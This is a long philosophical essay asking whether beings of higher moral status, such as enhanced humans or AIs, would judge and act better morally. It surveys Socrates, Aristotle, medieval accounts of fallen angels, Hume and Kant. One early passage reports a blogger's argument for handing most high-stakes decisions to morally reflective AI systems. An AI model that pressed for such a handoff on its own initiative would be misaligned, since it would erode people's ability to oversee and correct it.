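# Would Beings of Higher Moral Status Be Morally Better? Whether Enhanced Cognition Brings Better Moral Judgement and Motivation

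## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right, that is, what others owe it and what they may not do to it. Most people think a human has higher moral status than a sheep, and many philosophers trace the difference to mental powers, such as the ability to reason about what to do. Some writers on human enhancement argue that beings with far greater mental powers than ours would have higher moral status, and some add that these beings would also judge better what is right and be more willing to do it. Such beings might be artificial minds, or humans who had undergone cognitive enhancement, which means raising mental powers such as memory, reasoning or attention by education, drugs, genetics or machines.

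Much of the current discussion replies to Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), in which he doubted that there could be any status above a person's. Vojin Rakić disagrees in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* (2015), where he argues that higher status can bring better moral dispositions as well as better cognition.

If the claim is true, we have less to fear from such beings, because they would treat us well, and more reason to obey them, because they would know better. Rakić fully accepts the point about obedience. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a similar argument about machines. He would hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, provided the systems are coherent, thoroughly tested and "aligned",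 meaning roughly that they have the aims their makers intended. If the claim is false, greater mental powers might produce beings who have a stronger right than we have to medicine and protection, but no particular inclination to treat us decently.

### The four links

It is easy to hear the claim as a single thought. It contains at least four, and each connects one thing to another:

1. Greater mental capacity raises moral status.
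2. Greater mental capacity improves moral judgement, that is, an agent's verdicts about what is right, wrong or owed.
3. Better moral judgement brings stronger moral motivation, the pull towards doing what one judges right.
4. Stronger moral motivation leads to better action.

Capacity leads to status and, separately, through judgement and motivation to action. Status does not lead directly to action. Someone who expects beings of higher status to behave better is assuming that the powers that raise a being's status also improve its conduct. Fabiano (2024) points to this gap in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*. Humans, on the usual view, have a higher status than other animals yet wrongly harm them, so higher status alone gives no assurance about how beings above us would treat us.

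Each link can fail while the others hold. Suppose a woman's reasoning improves enormously, and she comes to understand moral questions better than anyone alive and acts on that understanding. Her neighbours would have excellent grounds for admiring her. Someone could accept all this and still deny that she has higher moral status than they do, in the sense that killing her would be a greater wrong than killing one of them.

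Enhanced cognition may also leave moral judgement unchanged. A tax lawyer might double her memory and analytical ability but use the gain only for tax law, or for finding cleverer defences of opinions she already held. Her views about right and wrong would not change. If she is conscientious, she would act on them faithfully, even where they are mistaken.

Motivation can go missing too. An accountant works out, correctly, that he ought to report his firm's fraud, and feels no pull to do it. His colleague down the corridor reaches the same verdict and does feel the pull. She drafts a letter to the regulator, and three weeks later it is still in her desk. In her case the break comes between motivation and action, where fear, habit or tiredness can get in the way. (So can a wrong postal address, for which nobody would blame her.)

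Philosophers call it "weakness of will", or *akrasia* in Greek, when someone acts against their own judgement of what is best. A related term, the judgement–motivation gap, refers to the distance between what an agent judges right and what it is moved to do. Rakić calls this the "comprehension-motivation gap", but he describes it as a distance between moral belief and actual behaviour, so his version covers both accountants. As an example, he imagines boarding a bus when he is tired and taking the one free seat ahead of an elderly lady or a heavily pregnant woman, even though he knows that this is not very moral. He thinks this does not make him a sociopath, but that a man who boasted about it would have something badly wrong with his moral sense.

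"Better judgement brings better motivation" may also mean either that it necessarily does so or only that it usually does so in creatures like us. A single person with good moral judgement and bad motives would refute the first version but not the second. A writer can instead make the link true by definition. Rakić does this when he defines the beings he wants to create as ones that always act on their moral reasoning, which leaves open whether greater mental powers would produce such beings.

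### Standing, status and persons

Buchanan distinguishes moral standing from moral status. For him, a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so one being with standing may count for more than another. Nicholas Agar adopts both definitions in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013), although he rejects Buchanan's doubts about higher statuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, however, the two terms typically have the same meaning. Rakić uses "standing" in his title but mostly "status" in his text.

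According to Agar, a being with higher moral status is more entitled to certain benefits and less eligible for certain harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the highest degree that philosophers commonly recognise, "full moral status", as centred on a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the sake of some other good. Only special circumstances override that presumption, perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake, and even then there is reason to regret the act. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. A lower status could then consist of weaker reasons of the same kinds, or of fewer kinds of reason. For example, there might be a strong reason not to kill a dog but only a very weak one not to kill a fish.

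Not every difference in proper treatment is a difference in status. Ron Sandler, in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), points out that dogs and dolphins may both be due compassion, even though a compassionate person would take only the dog for a walk. He also imagines mice whose engineered cognitive capacities make ordinary handling stressful for them. A compassionate keeper must handle these mice differently, but their status is unchanged because the keeper still owes them compassion. For Sandler, a being's status rises only when it becomes due a new kind of consideration. This is narrower than Buchanan's comparative definition, which allows one being to count for more than another within the same kind of consideration.

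The most important status in this debate is personhood. Agar takes from Buchanan a Kantian definition of a person as a being with a capacity for practical rationality, one that can answer to others for its actions and hold them to account for theirs. By this definition, a newborn baby is not a person, but a sheep altered to have these capacities would be. Agar also mentions a Lockean definition, on which persons are rational, self-conscious beings aware that their interests persist over time. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) brings another definition to the discussion of AI, based on John Rawls's two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. The paper offers this as an alternative to settling the status of AI systems by asking whether they are sentient.

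A post-person is a possible being whose moral status is higher than a person's. It would still be a person, since it would meet all the criteria for being one. A mere person is a person who is not a post-person. Presumably every human so far has been a mere person. Other authors call a post-person a "supra-person". These definitions leave open whether a post-person could exist. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, observes that most philosophers put humans at the maximum moral status, and that the standard phrase "full moral status" reflects this assumption.

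### Being better and counting for more

Agar distinguishes two senses of "moral enhancement". A moral disposition enhancement increases the moral value of an agent's actions or character. His examples, taken from other philosophers, are strengthening empathy and cooperativeness, or weakening emotions that get in the way of acting well. Writers who use "moral enhancement" without further comment usually mean this kind. A moral status enhancement changes what others owe the being, whether or not it behaves any better. Agar's example is a sheep that receives, through cybernetic modification, mental powers identical to those of a human person. The sheep should now have the protections due to persons, whether it is generous or spiteful.

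An ordinary case without any technology shows the same difference. Suppose a saint who has nursed strangers for thirty years lives on the same street as a thief who has been robbing people for just as long. Murdering the thief would still wrong him, because he has the same right not to be killed as the saint. The neighbours may reasonably lend their keys to the saint but not to the thief, and a court may send him to prison. These are responses to the character and conduct of each person, and they do not change the thief's right not to be killed.

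Philosophers mark this distinction in several ways. Buchanan's "moral equality assumption" is that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status, so thieves have it too if they can reason and answer for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a controversial "equal wrongness thesis", on which the intelligence or temperament of a victim with full moral status makes no difference to how wrong the killing is. Pelser (2023) takes a parallel distinction about respect from Stephen Darwall. All persons deserve recognition respect because of their equal moral worth, whereas appraisal respect depends on a person's excellences, so a saint deserves more appraisal respect than a thief but the same recognition respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) likewise separates the respect due to all persons "regardless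 of merit or ability" from evaluative respect, which people earn.

People blur this distinction in everyday speech. In a comment on Sandler's essay, Wendell Wallach asked whether we already raise criminals' moral status when treatment removes a cognitive impairment behind their crimes and we become more willing to grant them parole. Sandler replied that the example concerns how institutions treat people and need not involve any change in status. That seems right, because killing the prisoner was already wrong before the treatment, though the treatment may make him a safer neighbour.

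Philosophical theories give a better excuse for conflating the two. As Agar notes, a Kantian uses "person" for both a status and a moral disposition, because the capacity to make moral judgements entitles persons to respect. On such a view, what a being is owed depends on its capacity for moral judgement, but it can have that capacity and use it badly. The thief can tell right from wrong as well as most people, which is why a court can hold him responsible.

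### Two agents, with invented numbers

An agent with better moral judgement can still knowingly do right less often than one with worse judgement. In an invented example, agent A judges rightly in 95% of cases and acts on its judgement in 60%, while agent B judges rightly in 80% and acts on its judgement in 90%. To do right knowingly, an agent has to judge rightly and then act on that judgement. If each agent is as likely to act on its wrong judgements as on its right ones, A does right knowingly in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of cases, and B in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

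The remaining cases divide as follows:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rightly and acts on it | 57% | 72% |
| Judges rightly and does not act on it | 38% | 8% |
| Judges wrongly and acts on it | 3% | 18% |
| Judges wrongly and does not act on it | 2% | 2% |

A usually fails because it doesn't do what it knows is right, while B usually fails because it acts on a sincere but mistaken judgement. The comparison counts every case equally, but if B's mistaken judgements fell on the gravest questions, its 18% could do more harm than all the cases in which A doesn't act on its judgement.

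Improving A's judgement would not help it much. Even with perfect judgement, A would do right in only 60% of cases, still fewer than B. A would have to act on its judgement about 76% of the time to match B without judging any better than it does now.

The 60% figure also combines two of the four links. A might feel some effective pull towards what it judges right in 75% of cases and carry out the action in 80% of those, which gives 60%. Or A might always feel the pull but give in to fear in 40% of cases. An observer would see the same total either way, but a remedy for one problem might do nothing for the other.

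These numbers don't determine either agent's moral status. Suppose that, on some theory, the abilities behind A's 95% made A a post-person while B remained a mere person. People would then owe more to A than to B, even though they could expect B to behave better.

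## Ancient and medieval answers: knowledge, weakness of will and the fallen angels

The idea that a better mind makes a better agent is at least as old as Socrates. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates tells the sophist Protagoras that most people believe a man can know what is best and still do something else, because passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave. Socrates disagrees. He thinks anyone who knows what is good and bad will act on that knowledge, so weakness of will does not exist. Philosophers call this view Socratic intellectualism. If this view is right, an agent with good enough judgement needs nothing else to act well.

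### Why Socrates thought nobody does wrong knowingly

Socrates starts from what people say about a man who eats or drinks too much. The man knows that he shouldn't, he could stop, and he carries on because pleasure overcomes him. But what makes his drinking bad? People admit that it isn't the enjoyment itself. It is the disease and poverty that come later, and these are bad because they are painful. In the same way, surgery and military service are good, though painful, because they lead to health and to the safety of cities. Socrates asks whether people can name any standard of good and bad other than pleasure and pain, and Protagoras agrees that they can't. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

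1. Pleasure is what is good, and pain is what is bad.
2. So if pleasure overcame the drinker, a good overcame him.
3. He did wrong, so this good must have been smaller than the evils that came with it.
4. Nobody who is free to choose, and who sees which of two options is better, takes the worse one.
5. So the drinker did not see which was better. He misjudged the sizes.

Socrates also thinks we misjudge pleasures and pains because, like visible objects, they seem larger when they are near and smaller when they are far away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening's drinking brings 10 units of pleasure and the next day brings 15 units of pain. During the evening, the next day's pain looks like only 6 units, so the drinker thinks he is gaining 4 units when he is losing 5. Someone who had mastered what Socrates calls the art of measurement would count the full 15 units and not drink.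 Being overcome by pleasure is therefore, in Plato's words, "ignorance in the highest degree". Socrates treats cowardice the same way, as ignorance of what is and is not dreadful.

Socrates applies premise 4 to opinion as well as knowledge, so nobody who even thinks that a better action is open to him will do the worse one. Knowledge still has an advantage, because a man who relies on appearances keeps changing his mind as pleasures come closer, while the measurer's estimate stays the same. Socrates would have to say that the accountant who leaves her letter to the regulator in a drawer for three weeks thought, on each of those days, that it was better not to send it.

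The whole argument depends on premise 4, which is very close to what most people were denying in the first place. Socrates supports it by saying that it isn't in human nature to go after what one thinks bad, and the sophists all agree. He also makes the popular view sound ridiculous by replacing "pleasure" with "good", so that the drinker does wrong because the good has overcome him. But people who say that pleasure overcame someone are talking about the strength of his desire, which can grow as the bottle gets closer even if his estimate of tomorrow's pain stays at 15. Measurement corrects only the estimate. Plato later allowed for this kind of conflict. In Book IV of the *Republic*, he divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and tells of Leontius, who is disgusted with himself for wanting to look at some corpses but runs up to look at them anyway.

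This argument also falls short of the claim about greater minds, because the pleasures and pains Socrates weighs are the agent's own. A being that measured them perfectly would never ruin its health for a good evening, but it would treat other people well only if doing so was best for itself. Socrates connects the agent's own good to decent conduct by having the company agree that honourable actions are also good and pleasant, a premise nobody in the dialogue proves. He uses it to argue that the brave man who goes to war is choosing what is pleasanter. Socrates would therefore expect a greater intellect to be wholly free of weakness of will and also to be just, but he needs this extra premise to expect justice.

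### The most gifted natures, badly raised

A person can have great natural ability and never acquire the knowledge Socrates has in mind. Plato discusses such people in Book VI of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in the 1930s). A future philosopher must be born with gifts such as quickness in learning, a good memory and courage, yet Socrates calls it surprising that each of these gifts tends to corrupt its owner and turn him away from philosophy. He argues that the more vigorous a seed is, the further it falls short of its proper growth in the wrong soil and season, and that the best-endowed souls likewise become worse than others under a bad education. He adds that great crimes come from vigorous natures that have gone wrong, and that a weak nature never does anything great, whether good or evil.

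In Plato's account, the gifted boy comes first in everything, and his relatives and fellow citizens start to think of how they could use him. They flatter him early because they expect him to have power. If he is also rich, well born and good-looking, he soon believes that he could manage the affairs of all Greece and of the barbarians too. When somebody quietly tells him that he has no sense and will have to work like a slave to get it, he finds it hard to listen. If he does listen, the people who stand to lose his services will do anything to stop him. Shorey thinks Plato probably had in mind Alcibiades, the brilliant Athenian general who went over to Sparta.

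Crowds have the same effect in assemblies, law courts and theatres, where the young learn from their applause and anger what to call honourable. Plato compares the sophists, who teach the crowd's own opinions back to it, with a man who keeps a large, strong animal. The keeper learns which sounds soothe it and which enrage it, calls whatever pleases it good and whatever annoys it bad, and describes the result as wisdom. He may be very skilled at this and still not know which of the animal's desires are actually good.

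Plato makes two claims here. The first, that able people do more good or more harm than others whatever they aim at, is hard to dispute. The second is that a bad upbringing damages an able person's character more than anyone else's. His comparison with seeds supports this poorly, since some vigorous plants do well in bad soil. His account of flattery supports it better, because people have more reason to flatter someone whose talents they hope to use. Together, the claims suggest that greater minds would vary more in their conduct than ordinary ones, with some much better than we are and some much worse, mostly because of their upbringing.

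### Aristotle on having knowledge and using it

Aristotle, who studied under Plato, thought that Socrates had contradicted what anyone can observe. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he separates the weak-willed person from the self-indulgent one. The self-indulgent person pursues every pleasure within reach and thinks this is the right way to live. The weak-willed person doesn't think so, and pursues the pleasure anyway. Aristotle compares the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws and doesn't use them, and the bad person to a city that uses its laws but has bad ones. (Agent A, who judged well and often failed to act on it, resembles the city that ignores its good laws.)

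Aristotle's main explanation of how someone can act against what he knows is that "knowing" can mean either having knowledge or using it. A geometer who is asleep knows geometry but isn't using it. Similarly, Aristotle sees nothing strange in someone doing wrong when he knows it is wrong but isn't attending to that knowledge, though it would be strange if he were actively attending to it.

He adds that acting on a general truth also requires recognising a particular one. A man may know that dry food is good for people, that he is a person and that food of a certain kind is dry. If he doesn't notice that the food on his plate is of that kind, none of this knowledge affects what he eats. Strong desire can produce the same result. Suppose a man believes that he shouldn't taste something, but also believes that sweet things are pleasant. When he sees that it is sweet, his appetite leads him to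 eat it.

People in this state can still say the right words. Aristotle likens them to drunks who recite the verses of Empedocles, to beginners who string together the phrases of a science they don't yet understand, and to actors. He thinks anger and lust change the body much as sleep and drink do, so a man may say that he ought not to be doing something while he is temporarily unable to use his knowledge.

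At the end of the discussion Aristotle concedes a good deal to Socrates. He says that passion overpowers only perceptual knowledge, which concerns the particular case, and not knowledge in the full sense. This account fits the drunk well but not the accountant, who sees the letter whenever she opens the drawer and knows exactly what it is. Elsewhere in Book VII, Aristotle describes people who deliberate, reach a conclusion and then fail to stand by it because of what they feel. She is clearly one of them, and his theory of unused knowledge does less to explain her.

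On this view, a being with a greater intellect would know more, but would not necessarily use more of that knowledge when it mattered. Whether it did would depend on its desires and on how its upbringing had trained them. If its appetites were as strong as ours, it could be just as weak-willed as we are, even though it could recite more of what it had learned.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

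In Book VI Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom, though the two look alike from outside. Cleverness is the ability to find and take the steps that lead to any goal. It deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is mere villainy when the goal is base. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well about how to live and act. It includes cleverness but also requires good goals. Aristotle thinks people get these from virtue of character, which they acquire by practice and habit from childhood.

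Aristotle's reason is that vice damages a person's view of what is worth pursuing. He says that pleasure and pain disturb beliefs about what to do, though not the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Someone who has lived for pleasure no longer sees why he should choose anything else. Tobias Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2021), attributes to Aristotle the view that all evildoers are in some sense ignorant of the good, perhaps because poor moral education has distorted their understanding of it. Socrates would agree that evildoers are ignorant, but Aristotle thinks that bad character often comes first and produces the ignorance.

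Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, whereas defenders of the claim about greater minds expect better thinking to produce better character. He also thinks full virtue requires practical wisdom. A child may be naturally brave or generous, but these qualities can do harm without understanding, just as a strong man who can't see falls harder. The two requirements are less circular than they sound, because children begin by acting well under other people's direction and can develop virtue and practical wisdom together.

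Cognitive enhancement would presumably make a being cleverer and so better at pursuing its goals, which would make a being with bad goals more dangerous. Aristotle would also expect such a being's moral judgement to be worse than that of an ordinary person of good character, even if it won every argument with her. He says that a clever person may be weak-willed but a practically wise one can't be. A defender of the view that enhanced cognition improves moral judgement could reply that a sufficiently clever being would examine its own goals and discover that they were bad. Aristotle would doubt this, because the being would have to rely on its view of what is worth pursuing, which on his account is the part that has gone wrong. Hume went further and denied that reason sets our ultimate goals at all.

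### Angels as a test case

Aristotle usually explains wrongdoing by passion, bad habits or ignorance. Medieval Christian theologians believed that some angels had done wrong without any of these. Most of them took the story from Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, a twelfth-century compilation that became the standard textbook of theology. As Hoffmann summarizes it, God created all the angels good, and with their first free choice some turned to God in love while others sinned through pride and envy. Lucifer, the highest of them, sinned first. After this choice, the good angels could no longer sin, and the bad ones could no longer have a good will.

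The case of the fallen angels is useful even to people who don't believe in angels, because it lets us ask whether wrongdoing is possible without the causes that explain it in humans. Angels have no bodies to tempt them and had no upbringing that could have gone badly, and they were supposed to be higher than humans in nature and far superior in intellect. Hoffmann compares the story's role to that of thought experiments in philosophy today. He notes that medieval writers distinguished whether angels fell, which they settled by revelation, from whether such a fall could happen, which they could investigate by argument. Aristotle would have thought the idea absurd, because the purely intellectual beings in his universe can't change. Milton retold the story in *Paradise Lost*, and John Harris has since brought Milton's version into the debate about moral enhancement.

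The story of the fallen angels is very weak evidence about real minds, since theologians began with the belief that some angels fell and built theories to fit it. It is more useful as a test of consistency, because anyone who claims that a being with an excellent intellect cannot act badly has to explain what is incoherent in the story.

Medieval writers discussed the case in terms of two powers of the soul: the intellect, by which a person knows and judges, and the will, by which a person wants and chooses. They held that, strictly speaking, the person acts by means of both, but they often spoke as if the intellect itself judged and the will itself chose. Hoffmann uses "intellectualism" for theories that explain free action mainly by the intellect, and "voluntarism" for those that explain it mainly by the will.

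### Anselm's two wills

Anselm, later archbishop of Canterbury, wrote *De casu diaboli* (On the Fall of the Devil) in the eleventh century, before Aristotle's ethics had returned to western Europe. At the centre of this dialogue, a teacher and a student imagine God building an angel in stages.

Anselm imagines that God first gives the angel only a will for happiness, or for its own advantage. The angel can't help wanting to be happy. As it understands more, it can conceive of greater happiness and so wants it, until it wants to be like God. Anselm thinks this angel would be neither just nor unjust, since it has no alternative. An angel with only a will for justice would deserve no credit either, for the same reason. God therefore gives the angel both wills, so that it can either keep its desire for happiness within the limits of justice or give up justice for some advantage.

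The angels who fell gave up justice. Anselm doesn't claim to know which advantage the devil wanted, but says, in words that Aquinas later quotes, that the devil "sought that to which he would have come had he stood fast." The devil knew that he ought not to want it and that he would deserve punishment. Anselm adds that the devil could not have been certain that the punishment would come. If he had been, his will for happiness would have been enough to hold him back, and his obedience would have shown only that he wished to avoid misery.

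The student asks why one angel gave up justice while another, with the same powers and knowledge, kept it. The teacher answers that the devil willed it because he willed it, with no earlier cause pushing or drawing him. Many readers will find that unsatisfying. But if Anselm had said that the good angel understood something the bad one didn't, the fall would have been a failure of intelligence, and it would be hard to see why anyone should blame the devil.

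For Anselm, greater understanding alone makes a being want more for itself but does not strengthen its will for justice. So someone who enhanced only a being's intellect would enlarge its ambitions and have to rely on whatever sense of justice it already had.

### Aquinas and the rule that the angel did not consider

Thomas Aquinas had read Aristotle closely and wanted to keep the connection between choice and judgement that Anselm had loosened. He discusses the fall in a question from the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, which New Advent publishes in English as *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* dates the first part to around 1265–1268. One objection he considers is nearly Socrates' argument: everyone desires what is good or seems good, angels make no mistakes about what is good, and nobody sins by desiring what really is good, so angels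 can't sin.

Aquinas replies that there are two ways to sin. A person can choose something bad in itself, such as adultery, which always involves ignorance or error. The adulterer may still believe that adultery is wrong in general, but passion or habit leads him to treat this particular act as good to do now. The angels couldn't have sinned this way, because they had no passions and, before their first sin, no bad habits. A person can also choose something good but disregard the rule that governs it, like someone who prays while ignoring the Church's order for prayer. This doesn't require ignorance, only a failure to consider something that the agent ought to consider. An imaginary surgeon might perform a superb operation for the patient's benefit without asking for consent. She could have recited the rule about consent at any moment, but she didn't consider it.

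According to Aquinas, the angel wanted its own final happiness, which is a good thing to want, but went wrong by seeking it through its own natural power instead of receiving it from God. It did not try to become God's equal, because it knew this was impossible. Aquinas adds that no creature wants to become a different kind of thing, as a donkey doesn't want to be a horse, because it would then cease to exist.

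He also thinks no increase in intellect could rule out such failures. A craftsman's hand can engrave badly because the standard for engraving lies outside it; if the hand were itself the standard, whatever it engraved would be correct. Only God's will is its own standard, so every other rational being can sin if left to its own nature.

It is hard to explain why the angel did not consider the rule. If it chose not to, it had already made a bad choice, and that choice needs explaining. If it didn't choose, the failure looks like an oversight, which is a poor reason for eternal punishment. Aquinas addresses this problem in *De malo* (On Evil) with the example of a carpenter and his ruler. The carpenter doesn't have to hold the ruler all the time, and he goes wrong only when he cuts without it. This is a good answer to the charge that the angel's failure to consider the rule was already a sin,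 but it explains less well why a being with so powerful a mind would act without considering the rule.

Aquinas asks whether the highest of the angels who sinned was the highest angel of all. He says higher angels seem less likely to fall if we consider proneness to sin, but more likely if we consider motive, because the motive for pride is one's own excellence, and they had more of it. He gives motive more weight because the angels sinned by free choice and not from any proneness, so he thinks it more probable that the very highest angel fell. He uses the traditional meanings of the names to explain why the first sinner is called a cherub and never a seraph. "Cherubim" refers to fullness of knowledge, which is compatible with mortal sin, while "Seraphim" refers to the heat of charity, which is not.

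Aquinas adds that most angels stayed good, because sin goes against their natural inclination. He also holds that the highest of those who fell became the worst, because that angel had more natural energy and put all of it into what he did, and that angels don't reverse their choices. This suggests that most beings with greater intellects would stay good, but that those who went wrong would do so with great force and without repenting.

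### Malice and error at Paris

Aquinas and others who followed Aristotle closely alarmed some of their colleagues. They argued that if choices follow judgements, and people don't control how things strike them, it is hard to see how anyone is free. As Hoffmann explains, these critics also objected that this view made moral evil a kind of mistake. On 7 March 1277 Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, prohibited the teaching of 219 theses. Historians still disagree about his motives and targets, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*. More than a sixth of the theses concerned angels or the "intelligences" of the philosophers, and several concerned the will. Teachers could no longer maintain that the will necessarily pursues what reason firmly holds, or that if reason is right, the will is right. The list rejects this last thesis on the ground that knowledge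 would then be enough for a good will and nobody would need divine grace.

Yet around 1285 the masters of theology at Paris accepted the seemingly opposite proposition that there is no malice in the will unless there is error, or at least some ignorance, in reason. The dispute involved Giles of Rome, an Augustinian friar whose teaching had already got him into trouble in 1277. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome* records that the authorities examined his teaching again in 1285 and let him return to teaching after he retracted only some of it.

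This caused trouble because "There is no malice without error" implies that where there is no error, there is no malice. That is very nearly the thesis Tempier had banned eight years earlier, that if reason is right, the will is right. Anyone at Paris who wanted to respect both decisions had to find a difference between the two propositions.

The way out was that the proposition of 1285 requires error to be present whenever there is malice, but leaves open which causes the other. In his mature view, Giles held that sinners are ignorant of the real good because malice in the will has corrupted their reason's judgement. A man who wants to cheat his brother out of an inheritance, for example, might gradually persuade himself that his brother never deserved it. By the time he forges the signature, he sincerely believes this. His belief is false, as the proposition requires, but correcting it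 at the start would have achieved little, because he would have found another excuse.

Henry of Ghent, whose theory of free will was the most influential of the time, gave the will more independence. Hoffmann's chapter *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism* (2020) sets out Henry's reasoning. The intellect does not control its own acts, so any control people have over their actions must come from the will. The will can therefore choose against the intellect's judgement of what is best. Knowing about an object is only a condition for wanting it, much as light is a condition for reading but doesn't make anyone read. Godfrey of Fontaines, by contrast, defended a strict intellectualism. The debate went on for decades, as did the dispute over what Tempier had meant. *John of Pouilly's Intellectualist Reading of the March 7, 1277 Condemnation* (2023), also by Hoffmann, describes how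 John argued against Henry, thirty years after the condemnation, that its articles supported intellectualism.

For a strict intellectualist such as Godfrey, a better intellect should mean fewer wrong choices, because a wrong choice requires a prior failure of thought. Giles's view gives less reason to expect this, because if a bad will corrupts judgement, it could corrupt a more powerful intellect's judgement too. Henry's gives less still, since an agent could judge perfectly and choose against that judgement. All three could agree that wrongdoers generally have false beliefs about what they are doing, so finding such beliefs in every wrongdoer would not settle which philosopher was right.

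### Duns Scotus and the limits of judgement

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, adopted Anselm's two wills but treated them as two inclinations within a single will, one towards advantage and one towards justice. Like Anselm, he imagines an angel with only the inclination towards advantage. The angel would want whatever its intellect presented as advantageous, as automatically as a hungry animal wants food. Its superb intellect would make it better at finding what benefits it, but no freer than the animal. For Scotus, the will is free because the inclination towards justice allows an agent to hold back, and to value something for its own sake and not only for what the agent gets from it.

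Scotus holds that Lucifer went wrong by loving himself too much and then by wanting happiness without moderation. Lucifer was right that happiness was good, but he could have restrained his desire for it and didn't. In general, Scotus thinks the will can refuse what the intellect judges best, although nobody can want misery for its own sake. He therefore allows, contrary to Aristotle, that a person can repeatedly judge correctly what to do but choose otherwise, and so can have sound practical judgement without the virtue that should go with it. On this view, if we knew how intelligent a being was, or even how good its moral judgement was, we would know what it was able to choose but could predict very little about its actual choices.

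However, if two angels can share the same judgement and the same inclinations and still choose differently, nothing in either of them seems to explain the difference. Both voluntarists and intellectualists face this problem. Hoffmann finds that all the medieval thinkers he studies at least implicitly concede that free choices are not fully traceable to what the agent knows or thinks. Otherwise they could not have held the angels responsible. Most of them nevertheless deny that anyone does evil while fully understanding both that it is evil and what they will lose by it. In their view, the sinner's thinking also goes wrong, though they disagree about whether it does so before or after the will does.

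## Whether reason can move us to act, from Hume to the late twentieth century

Medieval theologians disagreed about whether the will has to follow the intellect, but nearly all assumed that we can use the intellect to learn what is worth wanting. David Hume rejected that assumption in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that we use reason to find out what is true and how to get what we want, but that only a passion, meaning any desire or emotion, can make us act. If he is right, better reasoning would not change a being's basic motives.

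### Hume's argument

The argument has two stages. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, discusses action in general, and in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* he applies the result to morality:

1. Reason does only two things. It works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it discovers matters of fact, especially what causes what.
2. Neither activity produces an action unless the agent already cares about something.
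3. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.
4. Morality does move people to act.
5. So morality does not come from reason alone.

In support of premise 2, Hume describes a merchant adding up what he owes someone. The total affects what the merchant does only because he wants to pay his debt. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another can't concern us if we are indifferent to both. Reasoning directs us towards what will bring pleasure or prevent pain, but the impulse to pursue it comes from elsewhere.

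Hume argues that reason can't hold a desire back either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A desire can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. We can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that won't work. A man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once somebody convinces him that it tastes bad. Where there is no such mistake, a desire isn't contrary to reason, even if someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

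Hume argues that people mistake calm passions for reason, which is why most would say they have felt reason struggling with passion, as Plato's Leontius did. Calm passions such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can influence us while barely disturbing the mind. Hume calls it "strength of mind" when calm passions usually prevail over violent ones. He would presumably say that the accountant with the letter in her desk has a calm desire to report the fraud, which keeps losing to a violent fear of the consequences. Making her better at accountancy would not strengthen either passion.

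Premise 4 is the weak point. Hume supports it by observing that people are often governed by their duties, and that nobody would bother to teach moral rules if they had no influence. This shows that moral judgements often move people, but the conclusion requires that they do so without help from a separate desire. Suppose that we discover by reason what is right, and that most of us also want to do it. Our moral judgements would then move us just as the merchant's total moves him, and reason could still be their source. Hume was too optimistic in saying that nobody would deny his inference.

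### Minds immensely different from ours

Hume's opponents believed that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even God. Hume answers that they have confused two claims: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." They would have to prove that knowledge of right and wrong influences every well-disposed mind, even where the minds differ immensely in other respects. He doesn't think anyone can prove this in advance, because we learn what causes what only from experience, and we should not extend what we learn beyond that experience. This gives us equally good reason to doubt that a much greater mind would have to be virtuous and to doubt that it would have to be indifferent or cruel.

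Hume also doubts that intelligence discovers right and wrong. If we examine a wilful murder, he says, we find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no wickedness until we notice our own disapproval. He compares a child who kills a parent with a sapling that grows up and destroys the oak it came from. Both destroy the cause of their own existence, yet nobody blames the sapling. On this view, a being without our feelings could know every fact about a murder and still not see what we object to.

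Intelligence would still make a large difference to what such a being did. A benevolent one would know better than we do what helps people, and its mistakes about this would cause less harm, while one that hated us would be better at hurting us.

### Kant on reason that moves us by itself

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could supply a motive of its own. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes the will as practical reason, the capacity to act on principles. He imagines a man in difficulties who is tempted to make a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. The man can ask whether he could want everyone to act on the same principle. He could not, because nobody would then believe promises, so a false one would be useless. Kant thinks that recognising the moral law in this way gives the man a motive, which Kant calls respect. Respect is a feeling, but reason produces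 it, so it does not depend on anything the man already wanted.

In Kant's best-known illustration, a kind man loses his sympathy for others through his own grief, but still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help has true moral worth only then. Hume could reply that a calm desire to do one's duty would make the man behave in the same way. The example therefore shows that people can act well without sympathy, but not that they can act without any passion.

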